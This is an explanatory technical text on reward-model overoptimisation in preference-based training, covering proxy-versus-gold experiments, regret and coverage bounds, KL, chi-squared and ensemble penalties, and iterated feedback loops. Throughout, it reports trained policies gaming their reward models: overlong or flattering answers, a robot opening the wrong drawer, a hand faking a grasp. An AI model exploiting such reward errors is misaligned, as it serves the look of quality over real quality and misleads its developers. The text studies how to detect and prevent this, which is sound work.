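Plotting true quality against the amount of optimisation requires measuring quality at many points, which takes a great many comparisons if humans are the judges. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as the preferred one. They then fitted smaller reward models, called proxies, to 90,000 of these pairs. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold reward.

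They optimised in two ways, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold reward closely followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d),

with different constants α and β for each method and proxy. Both curves rise, peak and fall. For best-of-n the peak is at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. Gao and colleagues note that this second formula probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

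The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The constants α and β correspond roughly to the two mechanisms. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d. Independent normal noise would make the gold reward grow more slowly than the proxy score but could not make it fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the shortfall in α to selection on noise. They attribute β mostly to extrapolation, which they illustrate with answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. In other experiments, they had seen policies produce very long answers where a short one would have been better.

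Larger proxies made the decline milder, and β fell smoothly with size. More comparisons also raised the gold reward, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the pattern was less regular than for model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

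A KL penalty during training raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given divergence but did not change the gold reward, so it had about the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning diverged much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a developer cannot assume that a KL limit that is safe for one method is safe for the other.

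The gold reward is a model that only approximates human judgements. If labellers prefer answers that merely look right, the experiment counts those answers as good. Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for stronger policies, which matters more now that models are stronger than they were in 2022.

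Quality fell in the experiment even though Kwa and colleagues measured thin-tailed errors, which should not make quality fall if they are independent of it. They explain this by arguing that the errors are not independent, because the responses the proxy overrates most tend to be bad in their own right, like the flattering responses in the table. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open ones.

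### The same curve in newer training runs

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer, as the proxy instead of a utility fitted to comparisons. The experimenters trained a model on medical questions and measured its gold score on a different, harder set. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, but the gold score had fallen by step 600. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Better methods of fitting comparisons would not have prevented these declines, because the error was in a rubric.

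*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model that never showed the early improvement. Training lowered its accuracy on 320 held-out examples by 43 percentage points: 141 answers went from right to wrong, and only four went from wrong to right. On a smaller set of 84 examples, accuracy was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. The full run had 476 steps, so a check in the first tenth would have caught the problem. The logged KL divergence was only 0.007 at step 45, but training software often logs an average per token, so the divergence for a whole answer may have been much larger.

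### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

In these experiments, a developer who measured success independently would have seen it fall. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which success rises but the policy still learns bad behaviour. A robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The upper drawer is already slightly open, and pulling it further while leaving the middle one shut counts as a wrong-object failure. The reward comes from Robometer, a model trained using comparisons between trajectories, which estimates from images whether the robot followed the instruction.

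Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the robot's policy against Robometer in five runs of 5,040 attempts each. They did the same with the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, which served as the true reward. They then tested the policies from 512 starting positions.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
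| RoboReward-8B, a second reward model | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Task completion in the simulator | 31.1% | 15.7% |

The effect also appeared on a physical robot, tested in 120 trials for each condition. Success went up after both kinds of training, but wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer and to only 10.0% after training on task completion.

Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. When Luo and colleagues compared a random success with a random failure of the starting policy, Robometer gave the success the higher score 85% of the time. But most of the failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved very little. When the comparison was limited to wrong-object failures, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

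Under a KL penalty of strength β, the policy with the best penalised score gives each trajectory its starting probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all attempts, which leaves about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt scored the average for its kind and β were 0.5, successes would go from 17% to 30%, wrong-object failures from 14% to 23% and other failures from 69% to 47%. Wrong-object failures become more common, even though successes score higher, because both score well above the other failures. If the penalty is weak enough, the policy concentrates on the trajectories with the very highest scores. When those are wrong-object failures, the success rate falls as well, which Luo and colleagues saw in two runs of a more restricted version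 of the experiment.

Under their rule, which needs only the starting policy, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. On a second task, stacking a red cube next to a decoy, they predicted before training which of three arrangements would go wrong. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. The rule held in all nine studies they applied it to, including seven where they made the prediction in advance. A developer can run the check by labelling between 120 and 512 attempts, but has to think of the wrong outcome before labelling it.

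Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward. After each attempt in the simulator, they put every object not mentioned in the instruction back in its original place, rendered the images again and scored the new images with Robometer. Success then reached 31.3%, and wrong-object failures stayed near their starting level, at 16.0%. The repair worked because they had found the cause and could reset the objects, which is harder to do when training on a physical robot.

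### Low average error and high regret

Luo and colleagues cite a general result behind their finding, that low training error in a learned reward function does not guarantee low regret (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*, 2025). Regret is the true utility of the best available policy minus that of the policy the optimiser chose.

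A fitted utility can have a small average error on its training data but a large one on the behaviour of a policy optimised against it. Suppose it scores one trajectory in 10,000 in the training data too high by 10 and scores the rest correctly. The average error on that data is only 0.001 because the overrated trajectory is rare. But an optimiser can choose a policy that always produces that trajectory, and the average error on that policy's behaviour is 10.

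The same reasoning yields conditions under which low error does suffice. Let A be the policy with the highest fitted utility Û and B the policy with the highest true utility U. The regret is

U(B) − U(A) = [U(B) − Û(B)] + [Û(B) − Û(A)] + [Û(A) − U(A)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, since A has the highest fitted utility. So the regret is at most the error on B plus the error on A. If neither policy produces any trajectory more than C times as often as the training data contain it, each of these errors is at most C times the average error ε on the training data, and therefore

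regret ≤ 2Cε.

With ε = 0.001 and C = 10, the regret is at most 0.02. With C = 10,000, which lets a policy concentrate on the overrated trajectory, the bound rises to 20 and guarantees almost nothing. In the example with x, no finite C exists because the optimiser chose a policy that the data did not contain.

A developer can satisfy the condition by restricting the policies or by collecting comparisons on the kind of behaviour those policies produce. If there are finitely many trajectories and all of them occur in the data, a small enough error is also sufficient without any restriction, but how small it must be depends on how rare the rarest trajectory is. If that trajectory makes up a millionth of the data, C can be as large as a million.

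A limit on KL divergence is a weaker restriction, because it constrains an average and still permits a large increase in the probability of a few rare trajectories. It is enough to limit regret if the error has thin tails. If the error under the reference policy is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, a policy with KL divergence K can have an average error of at most s√(2K). Its regret compared with the best policy under the same limit is then at most twice that. With s = 0.1 and K = 2, the regret is at most 0.4. The bound holds even if the error depends on true utility, but it requires the developer to know how the error is distributed over the reference policy's behaviour, including the rare cases.

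### What shows up during training

The clearest warning sign that an optimiser is exploiting errors is a fitted score that keeps rising while the win rate in fresh comparisons stays flat. Some gap between the two is normal, because selecting for a high fitted score also selects for noise that inflates it, even when the policy is improving. A win rate estimated from 100 comparisons also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so a real improvement from 55% to 60% can look like no change.

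The result of a comparison also depends on the opponent. In the example with x, a policy at x = 1.8 is well past the peak but still wins 59% of comparisons with the starting policy at x = 0, and only 35% with the policy at x = 1. A developer who compares each new version only with the starting policy will notice the decline late, so she should also compare each version with earlier ones from the same run.

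A rising win rate can hide an increase in one kind of failure. Suppose judges of the drawer robot prefer any success to any failure and treat all failures alike. The policy trained on Robometer then wins 55% of comparisons with the starting policy, although it opens the wrong drawer far more often. If the judges consider opening the wrong drawer worse than achieving nothing, the win rate is 50%, because the new failures cancel out a real gain in success. Counting successes and each kind of failure separately would show both changes. Judges can also be fooled in the same way as the utility model. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without grasping it.

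Changes in length or style are easy to track because measuring them requires no judges. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, list response length, markdown formatting, emojis and certain recurring phrases among the patterns that policies exploit. In *Better Call Reward*, answers grew by 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon as accuracy collapsed. But longer answers may be better, as they were up to x = 1. According to *AutoRule* (2025), Singhal and colleagues optimised length alone and got results comparable to using a learned reward model. If the judges also prefer longer answers, the win rate will rise with length and seem to confirm the improvement.

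Steady response length does not prove that the policy isn't exploiting errors in the reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, lowers positive scores for overlong answers and tracks response length alongside the training reward. This penalty removes one symptom, but the policy may still exploit some other feature. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studies training without a separate utility model, a length correction did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *Rufus-Air* also tracks a reward-model score on prompts from outside the training set. Such a check can miss exploitation if the same reward model does the scoring, because a model that overrates flattery will do so on new prompts too.

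A developer can also fit several utility models and check whether they disagree. This works well against selection on noise. In the example with 100 candidates, a second model with independent errors of the same size would give the winner 1.8 on average, where the first gave 3.5. The check works poorly when the models share an error. Any two straight lines fitted to comparisons below x = 0.8 rank x = 3 highest, and both Robometer and RoboReward-8B rewarded opening the wrong drawer. Scores that differ only by a constant can also raise a false alarm, so it is better to compare the models' rankings of the policy's current outputs than their raw scores.

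*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tracking how well the proxy agrees with an independent measure of quality on a fixed reference set, and treating weaker agreement as a loss of evidence for the proxy. It also warns that the set goes stale as tasks and models change. A developer who instead computes the correlation on the policy's latest outputs will see it fall even if the utility model has not become worse. In the noise example, score and true utility have a correlation of 0.71 over all responses but only 0.39 among the winners of best-of-100 selection, because the winners' scores vary so little. In *Better Call Reward*, the correlation stayed around zero during training and was often negative. Independent noise alone would not produce a negative correlation, so persistent negative values are a much stronger sign than a falling correlation that the optimiser has found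 a systematic error.

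## How far a given number of comparisons supports optimisation

The warning signs during training appear only once optimisation has gone too far, so a developer who wants to set a limit in advance needs to know how much optimisation her comparisons can support. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

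### A ceiling set by the data

Their model treats optimisation as picking one response from a large pool. The true utility of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. People have judged M pairs from the pool, and whoever chose the pairs knew neither the utilities nor the prompt. The starting policy picks a suitable response without regard to utility, so it averages μ. An optimised policy may use the comparisons in any way, as long as its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K. Its expected gain over μ is then at most

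σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives one limit on the gain from K and another from M. The limit from K uses the fact that, for any function f of the outcome, the average of f under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. Let f be t times the response's utility above μ, for some positive t. Utility is normal under the starting policy, so the logarithm is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, so the gain is at most σ√(2K).

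The second limit comes from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about other responses, so the policy's gain cannot exceed the expected amount by which the best of those 2pM exceeds the mean. For N normal draws, this amount is at most σ√(2 log N). The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average response. Judges' errors only remove information, so the limit also holds when judges make mistakes.

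With p = 0.01, the formula gives these values. KL divergence is in nats (natural-log units). The last column gives the n at which best-of-n sampling reaches the budget, using the standard formula K = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Comparisons | Largest useful KL budget | Ceiling on the gain | Equivalent n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 nats | 2.5σ | 56 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 nats | 3.3σ | 540 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.9σ | 5,400 |
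| 1,000,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.5σ | 54,000 |

The useful number of candidates grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, but a hundred times as many comparisons raise the ceiling only from 3.3σ to 4.5σ.

Aouad and colleagues advise setting K near log(pM). For 10,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, K is 4.6 nats, which corresponds to about 270 candidates, half the number in the table. The theory gives only a rough scale for the number of candidates, n, and requires a value for p, which nobody can observe directly. If p were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the useful n for 10,000 comparisons would fall from 540 to 56.

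Results can also fall far below the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues describe a procedure that takes √(2M) responses, compares every pair, and comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling when M and K are very large. With a million comparisons, it ranks 1,414 responses, of which about 14 suit a given prompt. The best of 14 is on average 1.7σ above the mean, compared with a ceiling of 4.5σ. With p = 0.01, their guarantee for this procedure applies only from 80,000 comparisons.

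### How well the formula fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. This model labelled 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a chatbot site. They fitted proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any n.

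For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. Replacing √(log M) with √M lowered this to 80%, and replacing it with M lowered it to 57%, so returns almost certainly diminish sharply. The exact formula is less certain, because log M without the square root explained 99.0%. The two curves are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the two larger proxies, the square root had a small but statistically significant advantage. When the team added noise that changed a third of the labels, the fit fell to about 95–96%, and log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

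The advice about K still rests mainly on the theory, because it concerns the position of the peak and these fits concern its height. The team also found each peak using the gold reward, which a developer doesn't have. She could instead use the result as a scaling rule. If fresh comparisons show that quality peaks at n = 100 for a proxy fitted to 10,000 comparisons, then under the model n = 400 is worth trying after she has collected 40,000. She would at least not have to guess p.

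### What similarity between responses changes

In the model, every response that appears in no comparison has the same expected utility, the average μ, so extrapolation brings no gain. If a proxy scored each response by its expected utility given the data, optimising against it beyond the useful budget would bring no further gain but would do no harm. A neural network instead gives unseen responses differing scores, and the optimiser selects responses whose scores are too high.

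Taken literally, the model also implies that no gain was possible in the experiment, because the test prompts and responses were new. The gain came entirely from similarities between these responses and the ones in the data. Aouad and colleagues include these similarities in p, which they describe as a notion of how well comparisons generalise across prompts.

Similarity can remove the ceiling altogether. Suppose utility is a weighted sum of features, the features are normally distributed in the starting policy's responses, and the fitted utility has correlation ρ with the true one. Optimising the fitted utility with a KL budget of K then raises true utility by ρσ√(2K), however large K is. With ρ = 0.9, a budget of 5.3 nats gives 2.9σ and a budget of 50 nats gives 9σ. More comparisons raise ρ and so increase the gain from a given budget, but the developer doesn't need them to keep optimising.

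That result holds only if the weighted sum stays correct far from the data. The fitted straight line in the earlier example with x did not. Similarity between responses therefore makes extrapolation both more valuable and more dangerous than it is when responses are independent.

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse a case in which utility is a curved function of one hidden direction in the input. A small neural network, trained on noisy numerical scores rather than comparisons, first learns the direction and then the curve. Once it has the direction, it can score inputs unlike any in its training data. But a KL penalty of strength β leads the policy to weight each response by exp(Û/β), where Û is the fitted utility. If Û is too high by 0.1, the response gets 11% too much weight at β = 1 and 148 times the correct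 weight at β = 0.02. Lowering β increases the possible gain but also amplifies the errors, so only a limited range of β is safe even for a network that has found the right direction.

### Measuring coverage

Whether extrapolation is safe depends on coverage, which is how well the compared trajectories represent those of the policy that the developer wants to judge. Let D be the policy that produced the compared trajectories. The coverage coefficient of a policy A is

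C(A) = E[Pr_A(τ) / Pr_D(τ)], averaged over trajectories τ drawn from A.

It equals 1 if A behaves exactly like D, and 100 if A always gives a response that D gives once in a hundred tries. The coefficient limits how much the errors can grow when the developer moves from the data to A:

average error on A ≤ √C(A) × root-mean-square error on the data.

In the earlier example, the model overrates one trajectory in 10,000 by 10, so its root-mean-square error on the data is 0.1. A policy that always produces that trajectory has a coverage coefficient of 10,000, whose square root is 100. The limit is therefore 100 × 0.1 = 10, which equals the model's error for that policy.

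KL divergence is a poor substitute for the coverage coefficient, C(A). Suppose A behaves like D, except that one time in 1,000 it gives a response that D gives once in a million tries. The KL divergence is only 0.006, but the coverage coefficient doubles from 1 to 2. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes penalising the chi-squared divergence, which is (C(A) − 1)/2 when D is also the reference policy.

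### Why the best fit can fail

Maximising the best-fitting utility is safe only if the data cover every policy the optimiser might choose. Pessimism, as in the ranking of Atari policies by their lower bounds, relaxes this requirement. The data then need to cover only the good policy that the developer hopes to match, because pessimism penalises poorly covered policies for their uncertainty.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that, in a problem with four responses, choosing by the best fit loses at least 0.1 of utility on average for any number of comparisons above one. The loss of a pessimistic version of this method shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

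A smaller example shows how extra data can fail to help. Response a has utility 0, b has utility 1 and c has utility −1. People compare a with b a thousand times and a with c once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, c has a 27% chance of winning its one comparison. If it wins, the best fit gives c the highest utility that the developer allows. The optimiser then picks c, which is worse than b by 2. The expected loss is 0.54, and a million more comparisons between a and b would not reduce it.

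A pessimistic developer judges each option by the lowest utility it could have before its observed wins became implausible, with a probability below 5%. This lower limit is −2.9 for c, which has a single win, and about 0.9 for b, which wins about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons. She therefore picks b.

Zhu and colleagues do this for utilities that are weighted sums of known features. They subtract from a policy's fitted utility a penalty for uncertainty much like the one that Duelling Posterior Sampling calculates. Because comparisons reveal only differences, they measure each policy's features relative to a fixed reference point, for which they suggest the most common features in the data. The exact calculation may not be possible with a neural network, so they point to approximations, including the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

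### KL and chi-squared penalties

A penalty for leaving the reference policy is pessimistic if it grows with uncertainty. Huang and colleagues compare how strongly KL and chi-squared penalties limit a policy's departure from the reference. If utilities range from 0 to U_max, training with a KL penalty of strength β can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about exp(U_max/β). With a chi-squared penalty, the factor is at most about 1 + U_max/β.

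Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in 10,000 tries, and the utility model scores it 5 and everything else 0. With β = 0.5, a policy trained with a KL penalty gives this response 69% of the time, while one trained with a chi-squared penalty gives it 0.11% of the time. The chi-squared penalty prevents a serious failure if the score of 5 is a mistake, but gives up nearly all of the available gain if the score is correct.

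Huang and colleagues use both penalties in χPO, a small change to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate utility model. They prove that the learned policy falls short of any other policy A by at most an amount that scales with √(C(A)/n). To get this rate, the developer has to set β to suit C(A), which she doesn't know. If she sets β without using C(A), the bound scales with C(A)/√n instead, so the same guarantee takes 100 times as many comparisons for a policy with a coverage coefficient of 100. The bound also contains a factor of exp(2U_max), which is about 22,000 when U_max is 5. This makes the bound useful for seeing how the error scales, but not for deciding how many comparisons to collect.

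### Ensembles

Disagreement between several fitted utility models can serve as a penalty as well as a warning sign. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine their scores. Suppose three models give one response 9, 1 and 2, and another response 3, 3 and 3.5. Ranking by the mean puts the first response ahead, by 4 to 3.2, because one very high score outweighs two low ones. Ranking by the lowest score puts the second ahead, by 3 to 1. The third method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, which puts the second response ahead if the multiple is 0.1 but not if it is 0.05.

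Taking the lowest score from an ensemble protects against an error unless every model makes it, as Robometer and RoboReward-8B both did with the wrong drawer. Ensembles also need more memory and computation, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this as a reason to look for a measure of uncertainty that needs less of both.

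*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEPO, which splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one policy on each, using a version of DPO. The combined policy weights each response by the lowest probability that any member gives it, after an adjustment that puts the members on a common scale. All members share one frozen language model and differ only in small add-on components, so the extra memory is modest.

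Adding members to the ensemble makes the minimum more conservative, but each member is then trained on fewer comparisons. The proof requires 19 members even for a single prompt with three possible answers and a 5% chance of failure. In practice, two or three members worked best, and on two of the language models a larger ensemble did worse.

### A well-covered answer that a cautious method rejects

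Barla and colleagues use a problem with one prompt and three answers to show how a chi-squared penalty can go wrong. The answers have average rewards of 1, 1.5 and 1, so the second is best. The policy that produced the data gave the second answer 93% of the time. The reference policy, from which training starts, gives the third answer 99.95% of the time.

| Policy | Share in the data | Coverage coefficient | Share under the reference policy | Coefficient if the reference policy had produced the data |
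|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 1 | 4% | 25 | 0.025% | 4,000 |
| Always answer 2 (best) | 93% | 1.08 | 0.025% | 4,000 |
| Always answer 3 | 3% | 33 | 99.95% | 1.0005 |

The chi-squared penalty depends on the last column, so it penalises the second answer as if it were highly uncertain and the third as if it were well known, when the reverse is true. χPO therefore settles on a worse answer. More comparisons would not solve the problem. Even if the developer knew that the second answer was better by exactly 0.5, the policy with the best penalised score at their setting of β = 0.001 would give that answer only about 12% of the time.

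DPO fails instead because a few lucky wins can make the first or third answer, which are both rare, look best. If the data policy draws both answers in a pair independently, only about seven pairs in 100 compare the first answer with the second, and six compare the third with the second. PEPO succeeds once there are enough comparisons, because its members disagree about the rare answers but agree about the second. When the reference policy and the data policy are the same, χPO and PEPO both do better than DPO.

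The mismatch in this example is extreme, but milder versions are common because developers often train a model on comparisons between responses that other models wrote. Barla and colleagues did so with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many models. According to an automatic judge, PEPO beat the starting model in 76% of comparisons for a Llama model and 87% for a Mistral model, compared with 71% and 83% for χPO. Each figure comes from the method's best stage of training, so stopping at the wrong time would give a lower win rate. That risk was greater with DPO, whose win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then fell, while PEPO's levelled off when the ensemble was large enough.

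### Allowing only supported actions

A developer can also forbid unfamiliar actions outright. Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, fit a utility to the comparisons and train a second model to imitate the behaviour in the data. The optimiser may then choose only actions that the imitator would take with at least a set probability. For simulated robots with continuous movements, they approximate this by allowing only actions within a fixed distance of the imitator's action.

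The tests covered nine datasets, each with a million synthetic comparisons. The method's scores totalled 670, compared with 530 for a KL penalty, 521 for no penalty and 439 for the imitator alone. A standard algorithm with access to the true rewards reached 731. The KL penalty had higher average scores than the method on two datasets, but the results there varied a good deal between runs. In several cases without the restriction, the fitted score and the true reward moved in opposite directions during training, even with a KL penalty.

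The restriction also makes the search easier, since the optimiser has fewer actions to try. That may account for part of the improvement, because the restricted policies often reached higher fitted scores as well. The totals use the best policy from each training run, so they don't show that a developer could leave the optimiser running safely. Even when each action is limited, many small departures can add up and take a robot into situations that the data do not contain, where the imitator is unreliable too.

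### What caution passes over

In the example with x, a developer who allows only values up to 0.8 loses just 0.04 in true utility, because she can reach 0.96 and the maximum is 1. But if true utility had continued along the fitted straight line, x = 3 would have had a utility of 3, and the same restriction would have lost her 2.2. People would have ordered every compared pair the same way in both cases.

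Training needs the most comparisons when it is meant to make rare behaviour common. Suppose a language model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 tries. A policy that always solved it would have a coverage coefficient of about 10,000 on the model's own responses. Under the bound of Huang and colleagues, even with the best setting of β, matching that policy takes about 10,000 times as many comparisons as matching the model itself. A cautious method with fewer comparisons may keep failing at the problem, even if the utility model scores the correct solution highest. The developer needs new comparisons that include correct solutions to find out whether that high score is right.

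## Collecting fresh comparisons while the policy changes

A developer who lacks comparisons of some behaviour can train a policy until it produces that behaviour more often, and then ask people about it. Doing this repeatedly joins the two routes. The fitted utility guides the search through policies that nobody has compared, and people judge what the search finds. One turn of the loop goes like this:

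1. Draw trajectories from the current policy.
2. Choose pairs of them and ask people which is better.
3. Refit the utility model.
4. Optimise the policy against the new fit for a limited time, then return to step 1.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), teams that build production language models rarely go through these steps only once.

The loop can still fail if each model is fitted only to the newest comparisons. In the example with x, the true utility is 2x − x², and a straight line fitted to comparisons below x = 0.8 sends the optimiser to x = 3. Suppose the new policy's outputs vary from 2.6 to 3. People prefer the lower values, so a line fitted only to their new answers slopes downwards and sends the optimiser to x = 0. Near 0, people prefer more detail, so the next line sends it back to 3. The policy keeps jumping between the two ends and never settles at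 the best value, x = 1. If the developer instead fits a parabola to all the comparisons, enough answers from the two ranges place the peak at 1, although nobody has judged an output there.

### Learning from short video clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the loop to deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent both the policy and the utility. The researchers trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games without giving them the score. Three processes ran at the same time: the agent updated its policy to increase the predicted reward, a program sent a person pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, and the reward predictor learned from the person's answers.

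Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The person could prefer one clip, call a tie, or say she couldn't tell, in which case the program dropped the pair. The predictor followed the Bradley–Terry model, with a clip's utility equal to the sum of the predicted rewards of its steps. It also assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, so it never put the probability of a preference above 95%. The two clips usually began in different situations, a problem with no known solution according to the 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what happened in the clip, regardless of what had led up to it.

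The researchers trained three predictors, each on a different random resample of the answers. To choose the questions, the program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the predictions varied most.

With 700 human answers per task, the robots performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 answers from a program that knew the true reward, they did slightly better than those agents, perhaps because the fitted reward also gave credit for behaviour that tends to precede success. The Atari agents learned from 5,500 human answers per game, with uneven results. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer answers from the program. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human answers, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other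 cars, and the agent beat one trained with the same algorithm on the real score. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

Contractors needed three to five seconds per answer, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Nobody had a reward function for backflips, but the team taught a one-legged robot to do them with 900 answers in under an hour. They estimated that they used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues but less than ten times as much human time, because Akrour's expert had to judge whole runs.

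They then tested asking all the questions at the start. The predictor received roughly the same number of answers, this time from the program, but only about the agent's early behaviour. It captured part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to strange behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept up endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A likely reason is that a beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, so the early comparisons included few clips of winning a point, which became common only as the agent improved.

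### How far to go between refits

Suppose a language model's answers vary in one feature, which follows a standard normal distribution, and the best policy has the same spread but an average of 4. For a shift of d standard deviations, the coverage coefficient is exp(d²). Moving the average from 0 to 4 in one step gives a coefficient of exp(16), about 9 million, and the average error can grow to about 3,000 times the root-mean-square error on the data. If the developer moves one standard deviation at a time and collects comparisons after each step, then at each step the coefficient is only 2.7 and the error can grow by a factor of 1.6.

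*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this result. If each round collects enough comparisons, the updated policy covers the target better than the previous one did, which reduces the next round's error even without deliberate exploration. A learner trained only on responses from the original policy needs a number of comparisons proportional to a coverage coefficient divided by the square of the permitted error. In the one-feature example, that coefficient grows exponentially with the square of the distance.

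Each step needs enough comparisons, which limits how short the steps can be. A developer with 4,000 comparisons can use 1,000 in each of four rounds or 100 in each of forty. With only 100 per round, she may not be able to tell whether the last step improved the policy. In the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues asked a quarter of their questions before training began, about a policy that acted at random. They then lowered the rate, so that after two million timesteps they asked half as often as at the start. This gave the agent a usable reward early and left some questions for behaviour that appeared later.

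### Which pairs to ask about

Most loops compare new outputs with each other. These pairs show which way to move from the current policy, but they may not show whether it is better than the previous one. In the example with x, suppose the developer fits a flexible curve instead of a parabola. Comparisons within 0 to 0.8 and within 2.6 to 3 determine the slope in each range, but no pair connects the two ranges. She could add any constant to all the utilities in the upper range without changing any prediction about the pairs in her data. If she also compares x = 0.8 with x = 2.6, the 93% preference for 0.8 determines that constant.

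New outputs may also share a fault. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a loop meant to remove a bias that training had amplified. In each round, the experimenters drew four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts from the best policy so far and had GPT-4.1 rank them. They added the rankings to the old data, refitted the reward model and trained again from the initial model. In later rounds the bias grew less, but the win rate also improved less. By then nearly every response from the best policy had the bias, so in most of the new pairs both responses had it. Such pairs contain no direct information about whether people dislike the bias, unlike a comparison between a biased response and an older, unbiased one.

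Asking about the most uncertain pairs can reduce the number of comparisons needed, but Christiano and colleagues found that their version of this did worse than random choice on some tasks. Predictors that share an error, like the straight lines fitted below x = 0.8, also agree about the pair that would expose it, so the program is unlikely to choose that pair. Including some randomly chosen pairs reduces this risk. The developer also needs random pairs if she wants to estimate a win rate, because judgments tend to split more evenly on the pairs a model is least certain about than on typical ones.

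### Old comparisons and old policies

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested several of these choices over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). They used a large reward model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues did. This model had 7 billion parameters, while the policy had 410 million and the fitted reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, they used the large model to label pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, then refitted the reward model and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

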